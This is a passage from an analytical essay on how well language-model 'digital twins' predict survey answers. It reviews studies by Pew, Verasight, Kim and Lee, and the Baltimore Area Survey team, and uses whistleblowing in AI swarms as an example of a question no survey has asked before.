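Nobody can yet inspect a model closely enough to say exactly how it answers a new question, but researchers can compare its predictions with those of cruder methods. One such method predicts answers from how similar the questions are in meaning. Someone who agrees that automated cars would be enjoyable will probably agree that they would be pleasant, and predicting this requires no knowledge of people or cars. Researchers found in 2014 that the similarity of the questions explained between 60% and 86% of the variation in answers to a leadership questionnaire, according to a 2026 paper that compares models with this method.

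Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl made that comparison in *LLMs as survey respondents* (October 2026). They used 22 questions and 500 respondents from a public dataset about automated cars, and 21 questions and 426 respondents from a survey about light electric vehicles. The data from the second survey are not online. They gave three models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, about 20%, 50% or 80% of each respondent's answers and had them predict the rest.

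The baseline turned each possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that I would trust automated cars". A program converted every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tried two such programs. For each hidden answer, the baseline picked the option whose embedding was closest to that of something the respondent had already said.

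The measure of agreement is a weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses more than small ones. It is 0 when predictions agree with people no better than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. With half the answers known, the better baseline scored 0.41 on automated cars and 0.38 on light electric vehicles, and the language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62 in a smaller check with 100 respondents. The models' scores fell below zero when they were prompted to contradict the respondents' earlier answers, so they clearly used those answers.

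On automated cars, all three models beat both baselines at every level of known answers. On light electric vehicles, the advantage was smaller:

| Share of answers known | Models reliably better than both baselines on light electric vehicles |
|---|---|
| 20% | none |
| 50% | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna |
| 80% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

With only 20% known, one baseline did slightly better than every model at preserving how answers to different questions vary together.

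Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have been trained on the public dataset or on some of the many similar studies of automated cars. With the less common subject and few known answers, the models may have relied on the general meaning of the sentences. This supports the idea that performance on familiar surveys overstates performance on new ones. The evidence is thin, though, because two surveys can differ in many respects besides publication, and equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models and the baseline work the same way. The test also scored individual answers, whereas a simulated public only has to match the share of people giving each answer.

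Similarity of meaning would be a risky basis for predicting opinions on whistleblowing in AI swarms. A sentence about a nurse who reports dangerous practices is close in meaning to one about an AI agent that reports misconduct, so a model relying on similarity would predict that a cashier who supports the nurse also supports the agent. But the cashier may care a great deal about the nurse's family, who depend on her wages, and neither sentence mentions them.

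A model can also use party identity as a shortcut. Shor and colleagues compared a range of models with more than 17,000 respondents to a 2021 American survey, on 30 policy questions. On every issue, the models relied heavily on the respondent's party, and they used other traits much less accurately. GPT-3.5's median error was 9 points for the whole public, but 11 for Democrats and 29 for Republicans. The error for the whole public was so much lower only because errors in different groups partly cancelled out. The newer Gemini 3 Flash had median errors of 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans, and every model in the comparison did worse on Republicans.

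Party helps predict a person's view on gun control, where American politicians and voters have had decades to take sides, but it helps far less on a question that no politician has mentioned. The prompt says the cashier usually votes Republican. A model could infer that she distrusts regulation and opposes new protections, or that she distrusts technology companies and wants someone to expose them. Both guesses extrapolate from something familiar about Republican voters. If the parties later adopt positions, their voters may follow, and the record up to the cutoff may not show in which direction.

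A model might also give the typical answer of a demographic group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models with a lookup table that predicts people's answers from their demographic traits. On the General Social Survey, the table and the best model were both right 58.9% of the time, and a small Llama model 49.6%. On the international World Values Survey, models that had to give a single answer scored 14 to 22 percentage points below the table.

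On established surveys, then, these models added nothing beyond a table of each group's typical answers. Such a table requires human answers, so it can't cover a question nobody has asked. A model can answer a new question, but it would have to guess the typical answer before assigning it to anyone.

### Why simulated answers bunch together

When a model relies on typical answers, the people it simulates agree with one another too much. An early example is the experiment described above by James Bisbee and four colleagues, published in full in 2024. They had ChatGPT 3.5 answer thirty times in the role of each of 7,530 participants in the American election surveys of 2016 and 2020, rating feelings towards various groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

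Simulated partisans varied less than real ones in how much more warmly they felt about their own party than about the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 16.1 points among simulated partisans, compared with 31.4 among real ones. The simulated gap was also too large on average. A researcher who planned a study from the simulated data would conclude that 33 people were enough to detect a change in the gap since 2012, but based on the real data, the study would need nearly ten times as many.

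More recent models still have the problem. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions as 2,012 Singaporeans, each described by 14 traits. The simulated averages were typically off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, a moderate error, but the simulated answers had less than a quarter of the human spread. On eight questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. For instance, they all agreed that immigration offers people from poor countries a better living, while real Singaporeans were divided.

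The exception was homosexuality, where the simulated answers had about two thirds of the spread of the human answers. Lam and colleagues think the model treats this as Singapore's one active moral controversy. If so, a model can represent disagreement when there is a prominent record of it, which a new question lacks.

Pew Research Center found the same lack of diversity in 2026 when it compared real survey respondents with ones simulated by Claude Opus 4.6. Asked whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade, 98% of simulated Americans said China, compared with 42% of real ones. All the simulated respondents said China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real ones. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer option that no simulated respondent chose, while every option in the human surveys was chosen by someone.

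The simulated respondents often favoured middle options. On a Pew question about how often people had trouble falling asleep, 77% of simulated respondents said "some days", compared with 36% of human respondents. But this preference can't fully explain how their answers differed from people's, because on a list of national issues they were often more likely than people to call something a "very big problem".

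Simple arithmetic explains much of the bunching. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second favour a measure. If a model gives every person the most common answer in their group, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second. Overall support is still correct at 50%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. If true support were instead 60% in the first group and 55% in the second, the model would put overall support at 100% rather than 57.5%.

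Pew's question about trade may be a case of the latter. "China" was the most common human answer, but only 42% gave it. If it is also the most common answer among nearly every kind of person in the descriptions, a model that always gives the typical answer will answer "China" almost every time.

The general relation is a standard result about variance, the square of the standard deviation. Let *Y* be a person's answer and *X* the traits in the description:

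$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first term on the right is disagreement between groups, and the second is disagreement among people who share a description. With groups at 60% and 40%, the total variance is 0.25, of which only 0.01 lies between the groups. The other 0.24, or 96% of the total, comes from differences among people with the same description, such as two 58-year-old rural cashiers who had different parents and bosses. A model that always gives the typical answer for a description reproduces none of that 96%.

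A longer description helps by moving some of this variation into the first term. Drawing answers at random in proportion to the model's probabilities could restore the rest, but only if those probabilities resembled the human shares. Lam and colleagues did draw answers at random, and the answers to the eight questions still collapsed, so the model must have put almost all its probability on one option for each question. The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant may contribute to this concentration, since it rewards a single good reply.

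Bunching enlarges the error from a wrong guess on a new question. If 45% of people favour protection for AI whistleblowers and 55% oppose it, a model that takes support to be the typical view and assigns it to everyone will overstate support by 55 points. A model that captured the division but slightly misjudged its size might be wrong by 10. Nearly all of the 55-point error would be transfer error, present before events or reflection had changed anybody's mind.

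### When people's reasons carry over

People learn nearly everything about cases they haven't observed by extrapolating. Pollsters infer a country's views from a thousand of its inhabitants, and doctors infer a patient's prospects from those of earlier patients. So the fact that a model must go beyond its training data is not an objection in itself. One can often predict opinions on a new question by working out which reasons people will find relevant.

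Suppose a city wants to charge companies for using delivery robots on its pavements, and nobody has ever polled residents about it. People have already complained that rented scooters block the way and endanger older pedestrians, and they have also said they like cheap deliveries. If most of these reasons apply to robots, a model that has learned how much they matter to people could predict residents' answers well, even though the question is new.

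There is some evidence that language models can predict answers to questions they have not seen. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), they predicted individual people's answers to such questions in a Mandarin-language survey, without any training examples from that population. They were exactly right 52% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 25%, and always choosing the most common answer would achieve 47%. A statistical model trained on answers from the same population reached 58%, only six percentage points better than the language models.

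However, the same method failed badly on one question about sovereignty. The language models averaged 23%, slightly worse than guessing, while the trained statistical model reached 56%, so the answers were clearly predictable from other things people in that population had said. The language models apparently lacked some local knowledge, and their reasonable overall score did not show this failure.

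Better descriptions of simulated people may help a model carry reasons over from one question to another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes them by their underlying predispositions. The researchers settled the design on one survey and applied it to others, changing little except a phrase naming the subject. On the General Social Survey, which differed from the first in topic, format and decade, their method reproduced the correlations between answers better than rival methods did with both models tested. But the researchers calibrated it with tabulated human results. Their success suggests that the structure of opinion carries over between surveys, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict the share of people who would give an answer when no human results exist.

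Commercial tests look less encouraging. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report errors of about two points on frequently polled questions and up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent ones.

Whistleblowing in AI swarms raises a difficulty that more data of the same kind would not solve. As a crude model, let *a* be the support for whistleblower protection that comes from wanting hidden harm exposed, in percentage points, and *b* the support that comes from wanting to shield a person from revenge. If 80% of people support protecting nurses who report dangerous practices, the record shows only that

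$$a + b = 80$$

For an AI agent that has nothing to lose, *b* disappears and support would be *a* alone, which could be 70% or 20%. Both figures are compatible with everything people have said about nurses. Surveys about whistleblowers in banks and police forces wouldn't help either, because these people also have jobs to lose.

A defender of simulation can look for old cases that separate the two reasons. An anonymous caller to a tax hotline exposes wrongdoing at little personal risk, and a smoke alarm warns of danger without having any interests. People have opinions about both, which a model could use to estimate *a*. But the model would have to treat the AI agent as more like the caller or the alarm than like the nurse, and members of the public might disagree about whether it is.

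## Evidence on questions the model has not seen answered

A model can easily misjudge whether an AI agent is more like a nurse or a smoke alarm. The third premise is that such mistakes are common enough to make extrapolation unreliable. The simplest test uses new questions asked when the world has hardly changed since the training cutoff, such as a city's first survey about its neighbourhood shops. Opinion has had little time to shift, so nearly all of the error is transfer error.

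### Questions removed from an old survey

Researchers can also make an old question new to a model by hiding its answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) did this with the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, using 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions that could be reduced to two answers, such as agree and disagree. Kim and Lee used Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, only to turn each question's wording into a list of numbers. A second network learned similar lists for each respondent and survey year, then combined the question, respondent and year lists to estimate how likely the person was to agree.

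Kim and Lee hid answers in three ways:

- They hid scattered answers, so the model had to fill in what some people said on a question that others had answered in the same year.
- They hid all of a question's answers from one year, usually leaving its answers from other years.
- They hid a question's answers from every year, for about a tenth of the questions at a time.

The score is the chance that the model rates agreement as more likely for a randomly chosen "agree" answer than for a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model scored 0.868 on scattered answers and 0.862 on missing years, but 0.701 on questions it had never seen answered. Losing one year of answers barely lowered the score, while losing all of them removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing, likely because answers from other years show roughly how popular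 a position is, which is hard to tell from the wording alone.

Kim and Lee chose the hidden questions at random, so on average these were no more unusual than the rest. The drop is therefore good evidence that missing answers alone make predictions worse. The hidden questions were still easier than most new ones would be, because the survey asks its questions in groups. When a question on climate change was hidden, the model usually still had the answers to others on the environment. Alpaca's original training data may also have included reports of the survey's results. On the other hand, Alpaca is very small by current standards, and larger models did better. The smallest of the three models Kim and Lee tested scored only 0.573 on questions never asked.

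The score of 0.701 is for individual answers and doesn't measure the error in the predicted shares. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which the model came within 3 points of the true share on only about 12% of never-asked questions.

Kim and Lee, citing Brand and colleagues (2023), also suggest predicting people's taste in drinks that no survey has covered. Market research has been hard to simulate, though. Verasight, for which Morris wrote his report, found much larger errors on brand awareness and product testing than on politics.

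### A zoning rule and a theme park

Morris compared simulated answers with a Verasight survey of 1,500 American adults from June 2025. He gave several OpenAI models each respondent's demographic traits, ideology and party. The best of them, GPT-4o-mini, had an average absolute error of about 4 points on approval of Donald Trump. He then asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, a proposal from the recent "Abundance Agenda" debate among Democrats:

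| Answer | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% |

The simulation was almost right about how many people wanted to keep the rules, but it put practically everyone else, including all the people who were unsure, on the side of limiting them. The average absolute error is 20.7 points, and leaving out the unsure answers guarantees at least 19.3 of those. The worst part of the failure, which the average doesn't show, is that the simulation put the less popular side ahead. If it had divided the unsure people in the same proportions as everyone else, 61% would have been for keeping the rules and 39% for limiting them. That would have put the right side ahead, with an average error of 19.3 points.

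This is only one question, and Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in simulations failing. Morris also gives GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff as September 2024, which needs checking with OpenAI because the company released the model in July 2024. An earlier cutoff would not strengthen the case for the simulation, since the zoning proposal would then be even newer relative to the model's training data.

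Simulations can also fail on familiar questions, so newness can't be the whole explanation. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) gave a newer model, GPT-5, each respondent's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. It was still off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status, a question Americans have debated for decades.

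In a broader test in December 2025, Verasight asked 2,000 adults questions that it had invited pollsters and market researchers to submit. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, simulated the same people with GPT-5.2. The average error across 52 single-answer questions was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care.

One contributor asked how interested people would be in visiting a theme park called "Trump Land". No such park exists and presumably no pollster had asked about it before, but the simulation was off by only 3.8 points. It was off by 33 points on a more familiar subject, whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones. Morris and Leff attribute the difference to partisanship. Their prompts included each person's 2024 vote, which predicts interest in Trump Land well but opinions about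 online degrees poorly.

Without such a guide, the model seems to rely on stereotypes. Verasight's published tables for this test include a question about how often people had found it easy to get the health care they needed in the past six months. Among real people, 43% said "always", but no simulated respondent did. Income seemed to determine the simulated answers. Every simulated respondent with an income below $50,000 said "sometimes", and 96% of those above $150,000 said "usually". Among real people, "usually" was about equally common in the two groups, at 33% and 34%.

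How strongly a question divides the parties explains much of the error, but there are exceptions. In the 2026 test of digital twins mentioned above, Morris and colleagues missed by 9.2 points on deporting all undocumented immigrants, even though few issues divide the parties more. They missed by 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, an old question, but by only 4.6 on a recent American military operation in Iran. They had also tried to avoid repeating the zoning result by telling the model that 18 to 35% of people would be unsure on obscure policy questions. Such an instruction can help only if the prompt writer already knows roughly how obscure the question is.

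### Predictions registered before the survey

In all these tests, the researchers could have adjusted their methods after seeing the human answers. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out with a prospective test, the strictest yet for simulated answers to new survey questions. They used the Baltimore Area Survey, which covers Baltimore City and Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they made a digital twin by giving GPT-4.1 the person's profile and answers to 258 questions. The twins then answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey.

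Bafna and colleagues registered the predictions on 8 July 2026, before the survey began. A new sample of 1,161 residents then answered the same questions. The test therefore shows how well the twins predicted the population, not whether each twin matched its own person. The researchers wanted to help survey designers choose among draft questions, so they mainly checked whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly.

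They measured this with a rank correlation. Let *dᵢ* be the difference between question *i*'s place in the simulated order and its place in the human order, and let *n* be the number of questions. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Even real people don't reproduce an order perfectly, so Bafna and colleagues also split the 2026 respondents into random halves and compared the halves with each other:

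| Basis of the order | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

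The predicted order of the average answers was clearly better than chance, but with only 22 questions, the plausible range for the correlation is 0.34 to 0.90. Bafna and colleagues disclose that an error in their code had discarded valid simulated answers on four questions, so they recalculated the predictions from the stored answers without generating new ones. With the predictions as registered, the correlation for average answers is 0.62, and the result for employment no longer passes their threshold.

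The twins' averages were often close to the residents'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.06, or about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale, and 14 of the 22 predictions fell within 0.10. A few errors were very large. The twins overstated how much people walk, and 85% of them answered "a few times a week", compared with 16% of residents.

The simulation did not correctly rank the questions by variance. The twins' answers also varied too little, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 among residents. Fine-tuning the model on 85 earlier respondents raised the rank correlation for variance to 0.44.

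The failure on ideology is less informative than it looks because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore gave similar answers to most of these questions. Sampling noise therefore largely determined the order of the gaps between them, and that order barely matched between the two halves of the human sample. But ideology had also been the only division to fail in a trial run on the 2024 survey, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

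### How new the Baltimore questions were

Only nine of the 22 questions were wholly new. Four were about neighbourhood businesses and three about how residents open their windows. The other two were about fear of deportation and trust in Johns Hopkins University. Of the rest, three had appeared in earlier years with different answer options, and residents had answered the remaining ten in 2024.

If newness were the main problem, the simulation should have done worst on the nine. Bafna and colleagues publish the predicted and observed average for every question, which makes this easy to check. The last column shows how far off someone would have been who always guessed the middle of the scale:

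| Questions | Number | Average error of the simulation | Average error of guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly new | 9 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| New answer options | 3 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Asked in 2024 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The simulation did best on the wholly new questions. On the ten from 2024, it barely beat always guessing the middle of the scale. The large errors were on questions that depend on particular circumstances, such as how many neighbours people know by name or where they would go if they moved. Changes in opinion since 2025 explain little of this, since the human averages on 44 questions from both years were in almost the same order.

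For one of the ten, the model copied an answer it already had. The 2025 survey had asked whether people had opened any windows in the past 24 hours, and each twin's prompt included that person's answer. Every twin repeated it, so the simulation predicted 64%, but the real share in 2026 was about 38%. Six further questions on transport problems also repeated questions from the prompt word for word. People's answers to those had hardly changed, so copying worked very well. If Bafna and colleagues had counted them in the main test, the rank correlation for average answers would have risen from 0.71 to 0.86. A company could make its simulation look much better by mixing old questions into a test of new ones.

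The nine new questions were fairly easy, though. Reporting how wide a window was opened doesn't require an opinion, and a twin that has already described its neighbourhood in dozens of answers has a good basis for judging the local shops. The largest error of the nine was on the question closest to a live political issue, fear of deportation. The twins' average was 0.02, or almost none, compared with 0.16 among residents.

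Like the simulated respondents in the Pew study, the Baltimore twins overstated the public's knowledge. The survey asked people which of 11 neighbourhoods they knew nothing about. The simulation put the share who knew nothing about Homeland at 4%, but the real share was 56%.

### Ranking questions and estimating shares

The simulated answers put the Baltimore questions in roughly the right order, but their distribution was wrong on 20 of the 22, according to a standard statistical test. These findings are compatible. Suppose 30%, 45% and 60% of people support three proposals, and a simulation gives 50%, 65% and 80%. The order is perfect, with a rank correlation of 1, but every share is 20 points too high, and the simulation wrongly shows a majority for the second proposal.

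Ranking questions is easier than estimating shares only when the true shares are far enough apart. If true support for the three proposals is 48%, 50% and 52%, and the simulation gives 52%, 50% and 48%, the average error is under 3 points but the order is reversed. The Baltimore averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.95, and a person could have placed some of them using common sense, such as knowing that most people hardly ever cycle. Two crude methods based on the 2025 answers reached rank correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, so the model clearly added something. But one of those methods used the answers to the most similarly worded question, and it matched questions about walking and driving with one about attending church. Guesses from someone who knows Baltimore would have been a harder standard.

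Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. A government considering three possible rules for whistleblowing in AI swarms might want to know which is the most popular, and the three could easily be nearly tied. If it wants to know whether a majority supports any of them, it needs the percentage of people who support each one.

A more promising use would be to decide which of fifty questions deserve a real citizens' panel. The government would probably want the questions on which people disagree most, but the Baltimore simulation failed to rank questions by variance. The government might also want questions that divide people by characteristics such as race or employment. The model usually predicted correctly which group would score higher, but it was much worse at identifying which gaps were large. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the gaps by size alone, the correlation between simulated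 and actual gaps was 0.48 for city versus county residents, but −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Estimating a change can also be easier than estimating a share. In a survey experiment, researchers show some people a message, show others a different message or none, and compare their answers. Let *p₀* be the share in favour without the message and *p₁* the share with it. A simulation gives the shares *p₀* + *e₀* and *p₁* + *e₁*, where *e₀* and *e₁* are its errors. Its error about the message's effect is then

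$$[(p_1 + e_1) - (p_0 + e_0)] - (p_1 - p_0) = e_1 - e_0$$

If a message raises support from 40% to 46% and a simulation shows a rise from 60% to 66%, both simulated shares are 20 points too high, but the 6-point effect is correct.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested such predictions on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans under each condition, then compared the answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts did. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the same team reported a correlation of 0.85 for a nearly identical set of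 experiments.

Some of the experiments were unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, and nobody had posted their results online. The correlation remained high for these, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that models always fail when they haven't seen the answers. It is a little weaker than the Baltimore evidence in one respect, because the human results already existed when the researchers made the predictions.

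Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still contain large errors, because correlation ignores scale. If three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Bunching might be one cause, because a message that would persuade one person in ten may change the typical answer of a whole group, and then every simulated member of that group changes sides at once. The correlations were lower for 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), although there the model did about as well as pooled experts.

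Experiments outside surveys suggest that some subjects are harder to predict than others. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a model predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics research, and 78% of its predictions were correct. The model was less accurate on complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Since the experiments came from published work, some may have been in the model's training data, so the 78% may overstate its accuracy on new experiments. The weakness on ethical dilemmas suggests that models may also do poorly on a question like whistleblowing in AI swarms, which is largely a moral one.

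### Which kind of newness hurts

The evidence on whether new questions are harder to predict seems to conflict. Kim and Lee's model did much worse once they hid every answer to a question, but the Baltimore simulation did best on its newest questions. Part of the explanation may be that the Baltimore simulation used GPT-4.1, which is far more capable than Kim and Lee's Alpaca, and gave it 258 answers from each person. The other part is how the questions were chosen. Kim and Lee hid questions at random, which separates the effect of missing answers from everything else that makes a question hard. In Baltimore, the new questions happened to be on easier subjects than the old ones, so the comparison can't rule out that newness reduces accuracy. It does show that a capable model with detailed descriptions of people can predict answers to some questions without any record of how people answered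 them.

The model instead needs information in the description that indicates the answer. For Trump Land, party was enough. For the neighbourhood businesses, the most useful information was probably the twins' earlier answers about where they lived. The zoning proposal had no comparable indicator, since it came out of a dispute among Democrats and close to a third of people had no view of it. Online degrees also lacked one, and the simulation failed there although the subject was old. A new question is therefore risky mainly when neither party nor any other known trait predicts the answer, or when many people are unsure.

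New questions probably have both problems more often than old ones, since the parties may not have taken sides yet and people have had less time to form a view. Whistleblowing in AI swarms closely fits this description. If a digital twin of the cashier from Arkansas were built from 258 answers about her street, job and finances, hardly any of those answers would help the model predict whether she would protect an AI agent.

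The third premise is therefore too broad if it covers every question without recorded answers, but it looks plausible for unfamiliar policies on which the parties have not yet taken sides. There is little direct evidence for that narrower claim, and the zoning result is the clearest example so far. A better test would follow the Baltimore design with several dozen policy proposals that no pollster has asked about, half of them on subjects that already divide the parties. If the simulation did much worse on the proposals that don't fall along existing party divisions, that would support the premise in the cases that matter most for unprecedented questions.

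## Evidence on events and opinion shifts after the training cutoff

A question about whistleblowing in AI swarms would be hard to simulate even without a recent incident. If a swarm had just shut down a hospital's computers, people might think differently than they did the year before, and the model's training data would contain nothing about the incident. The third premise, that extrapolation is unreliable, looks most convincing in cases like this, where a shift in opinion adds to the transfer error. The most detailed evidence comes from the Pew Research Center study of September 2026, which compared simulated answers with surveys taken months after the model's training data ended.

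### How Pew simulated its own panel

Pew Research Center regularly surveys the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative group of randomly selected adults. Pew chose three of the panel's surveys from early 2026 and built a digital twin of each participant who had also completed its 2025 survey on political types. To save money, it simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people who answered in January.

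| Human survey, 2026 | Digital twins | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20–26 January | 6,700 | 11.4 points |
| 23–30 March | 3,398 | 14.7 points |
| 20–26 April | 4,981 | 11.2 points |

Across all three surveys, which contained nearly 300 questions, Pew Research Center puts the average absolute error at 12 points.

Each twin's prompt gave the real person's age, education, income, county, religious attendance and votes in 2022 and 2024, among other traits, along with 71 more answers from the 2025 survey. Pew also had GPT-5.1 write an "expert reflection" on each person, a short note in the voice of a social scientist about what the profile implied. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered one question at a time, with the twin's earlier answers added to the prompt. Each twin got the questions in the same order and language as the real person.

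Pew began most of the simulations the day after the human survey closed. January was the exception, because Pew used that survey to choose its settings and ran the simulations over several weeks. Choosing settings on a survey can make the error on that survey look too small, but the January error was practically the same as April's.

All three surveys took place well after the model's training data ended. Anthropic's support page gives August 2025 as the end date. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists May 2025 as the end date for public internet data and gives none for the other data. May is probably the better date for what the model could have learned about opinion, because most reports of poll results are on the public internet. The first survey took place about eight months after May 2025.

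Some of Pew's choices probably raised the error. Pew acknowledges that asking a model directly for a population's percentages is generally more accurate than adding up simulated individuals, but it wanted to see which people and questions the simulation got wrong. It also ran the January comparison at a low reasoning setting, which limits how much a model reasons before answering. The error also varied by model. According to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), GPT-5.1 had an error of 13.3 points on the January survey, about two points worse than Opus 4.6.

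### An approval rating that stayed at 46%

Pew Research Center asked about Donald Trump's job performance in two of the surveys it simulated. Real approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while simulated approval was 46% both times. Pew presents this as a failure to capture the decline since Trump's return to office, and it looks like a clear case of a model reproducing outdated opinion.

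Pew's earlier surveys show that most of the decline happened while the training data were still being collected. The table compares the simulated 46% with every survey in the series, on the assumption that the twins would have given the same answer at earlier dates:

| Survey | People who approved | Simulated 46% minus the real share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 47% | −1 |
| Spring 2025 | 40% | +6 |
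| June 2025 | 41% | +5 |
| August 2025 | 38% | +8 |
| Autumn 2025 | 40% | +6 |
| January 2026 | 37% | +9 |
| April 2026 | 34% | +12 |

The 12-point error in April has two parts, a transfer error and an opinion shift. If the cutoff is August 2025, the transfer error is 46 − 38 = 8 points and the opinion shift is 38 − 34 = 4. If the spring survey is the last one the model could have learned about, each is 6 points. The cutoff therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the error in April, and for 1 to 3 of the 9 points in January.

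Repeating an earlier poll figure would have been more accurate than the simulation. The August 2025 figure of 38% would have been off by 1 point in January and 4 in April, and the spring figure of 40% would have been off by 3 and 6 points. Any simulation of a regularly polled question should have to beat the last published poll.

Nearly all of the error was among Republicans and people who lean Republican, whom Pew groups together. Their simulated approval was 88% in both surveys, while their real approval was 72% in January and 69% in April. But their real approval had already been 74% in August 2025. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the simulation was off by 1 point in January and 3 in April.

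At least two things could explain why the model's estimate was too high even for mid-2025. The training data may have contained far more text about the start of Trump's term, when approval really was 47%, than about the following summer. Bunching could also have raised the estimate by turning a large majority among Republicans into near unanimity. Such a miss isn't inevitable, since the digital twins that Morris and colleagues built for Verasight in 2026 came within 2.1 points on Trump's approval.

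### Iran and masked immigration officers

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began on 28 February 2026, after any date Anthropic gives for the end of the model's data. Pew's results, again counting people who lean towards a party as members of it, were:

| Statement | Democrats, real and simulated | Republicans, real and simulated | Everyone, real and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
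| Approve of the strikes on Iran | 9% and 9% | 67% and 93% | 36% and 48% |
| Confident that Trump can make good decisions on Iran | 7% and 4% | 66% and 89% | 35% and 45% |
| The US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 19% and 10% | 65% and 94% | 41% and 51% |
| The conflict will make the Iranian people worse off | 56% and 94% | 17% and 13% | 36% and 55% |

Pew concludes that the simulation consistently overstated support for the conflict. This fits the first three statements but not the fourth, where the simulated public was 19 points more pessimistic than the real one. On all four statements, the simulation exaggerated the gap between the parties, which was 81 to 85 points in the simulation and 39 to 59 points among the real public.

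That is close to the 80-point simulated gap on Trump's approval in April. The twins answered questions about casualties and the fate of the Iranian people much as if someone had asked whether they approved of Trump. Many real Republicans approved of Trump but had doubts about the war, and many Democrats opposed the war without thinking it would leave Iranians worse off.

The comparison also helps estimate how much of the error came from the war being new. The simulation overstated Republicans' approval of Trump in April by 19 points, and their support on the first three statements about Iran by 26, 23 and 29 points. If the 19 points reflect a general tendency to make Republicans too loyal, only 4 to 10 points of the error on Iran could be specific to the war. This calculation is rough, because the questions differ and part of the 19 points is itself an opinion shift after the cutoff. But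 it suggests that a model with perfect knowledge of the war's first weeks could still have been badly wrong about Republicans.

On immigration officers, the simulation erred in the opposite direction, understating the gap between the parties. A federal operation called Metro Surge had caused a public dispute in the winter of 2025–26, partly because officers covered their faces. Pew found that 38% of people thought this was acceptable, compared with 17% of simulated respondents. Among Republicans, the shares were 67% and 35%. The gap between the parties was 56 points in Pew's survey and 34 points in the simulation.

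One plausible explanation is that the question became a test of support for Trump's immigration policy only after most of the training data were written. Earlier text would have included plenty of reasons why a conservative might object to masked government agents who can't be identified. The twins also overstated support for letting people film the officers, putting it at 86% when it was 74%, and the error was nearly the same size in both parties.

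The lack of news from that winter can't fully explain Opus 4.6's error on the question about masks, however. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists the questions on which at least one model had an average error of 5 points or less. The list includes the masks question, which Opus 4.6 missed by 21 points, so GPT-5.1 must have been the accurate model. GPT-5.1 did better on this recent controversy even though its data is older, with a knowledge cutoff that OpenAI gives as September 2024.

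### Familiar questions went wrong too

Pew says that its simulations failed especially, though not always, when circumstances had developed after the cutoff. Its examples are consistent with this, but its averages don't show it. Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before. The average error on these was 12 points, the same as in the whole study, and it didn't depend on how much opinion had changed since Pew first asked them.

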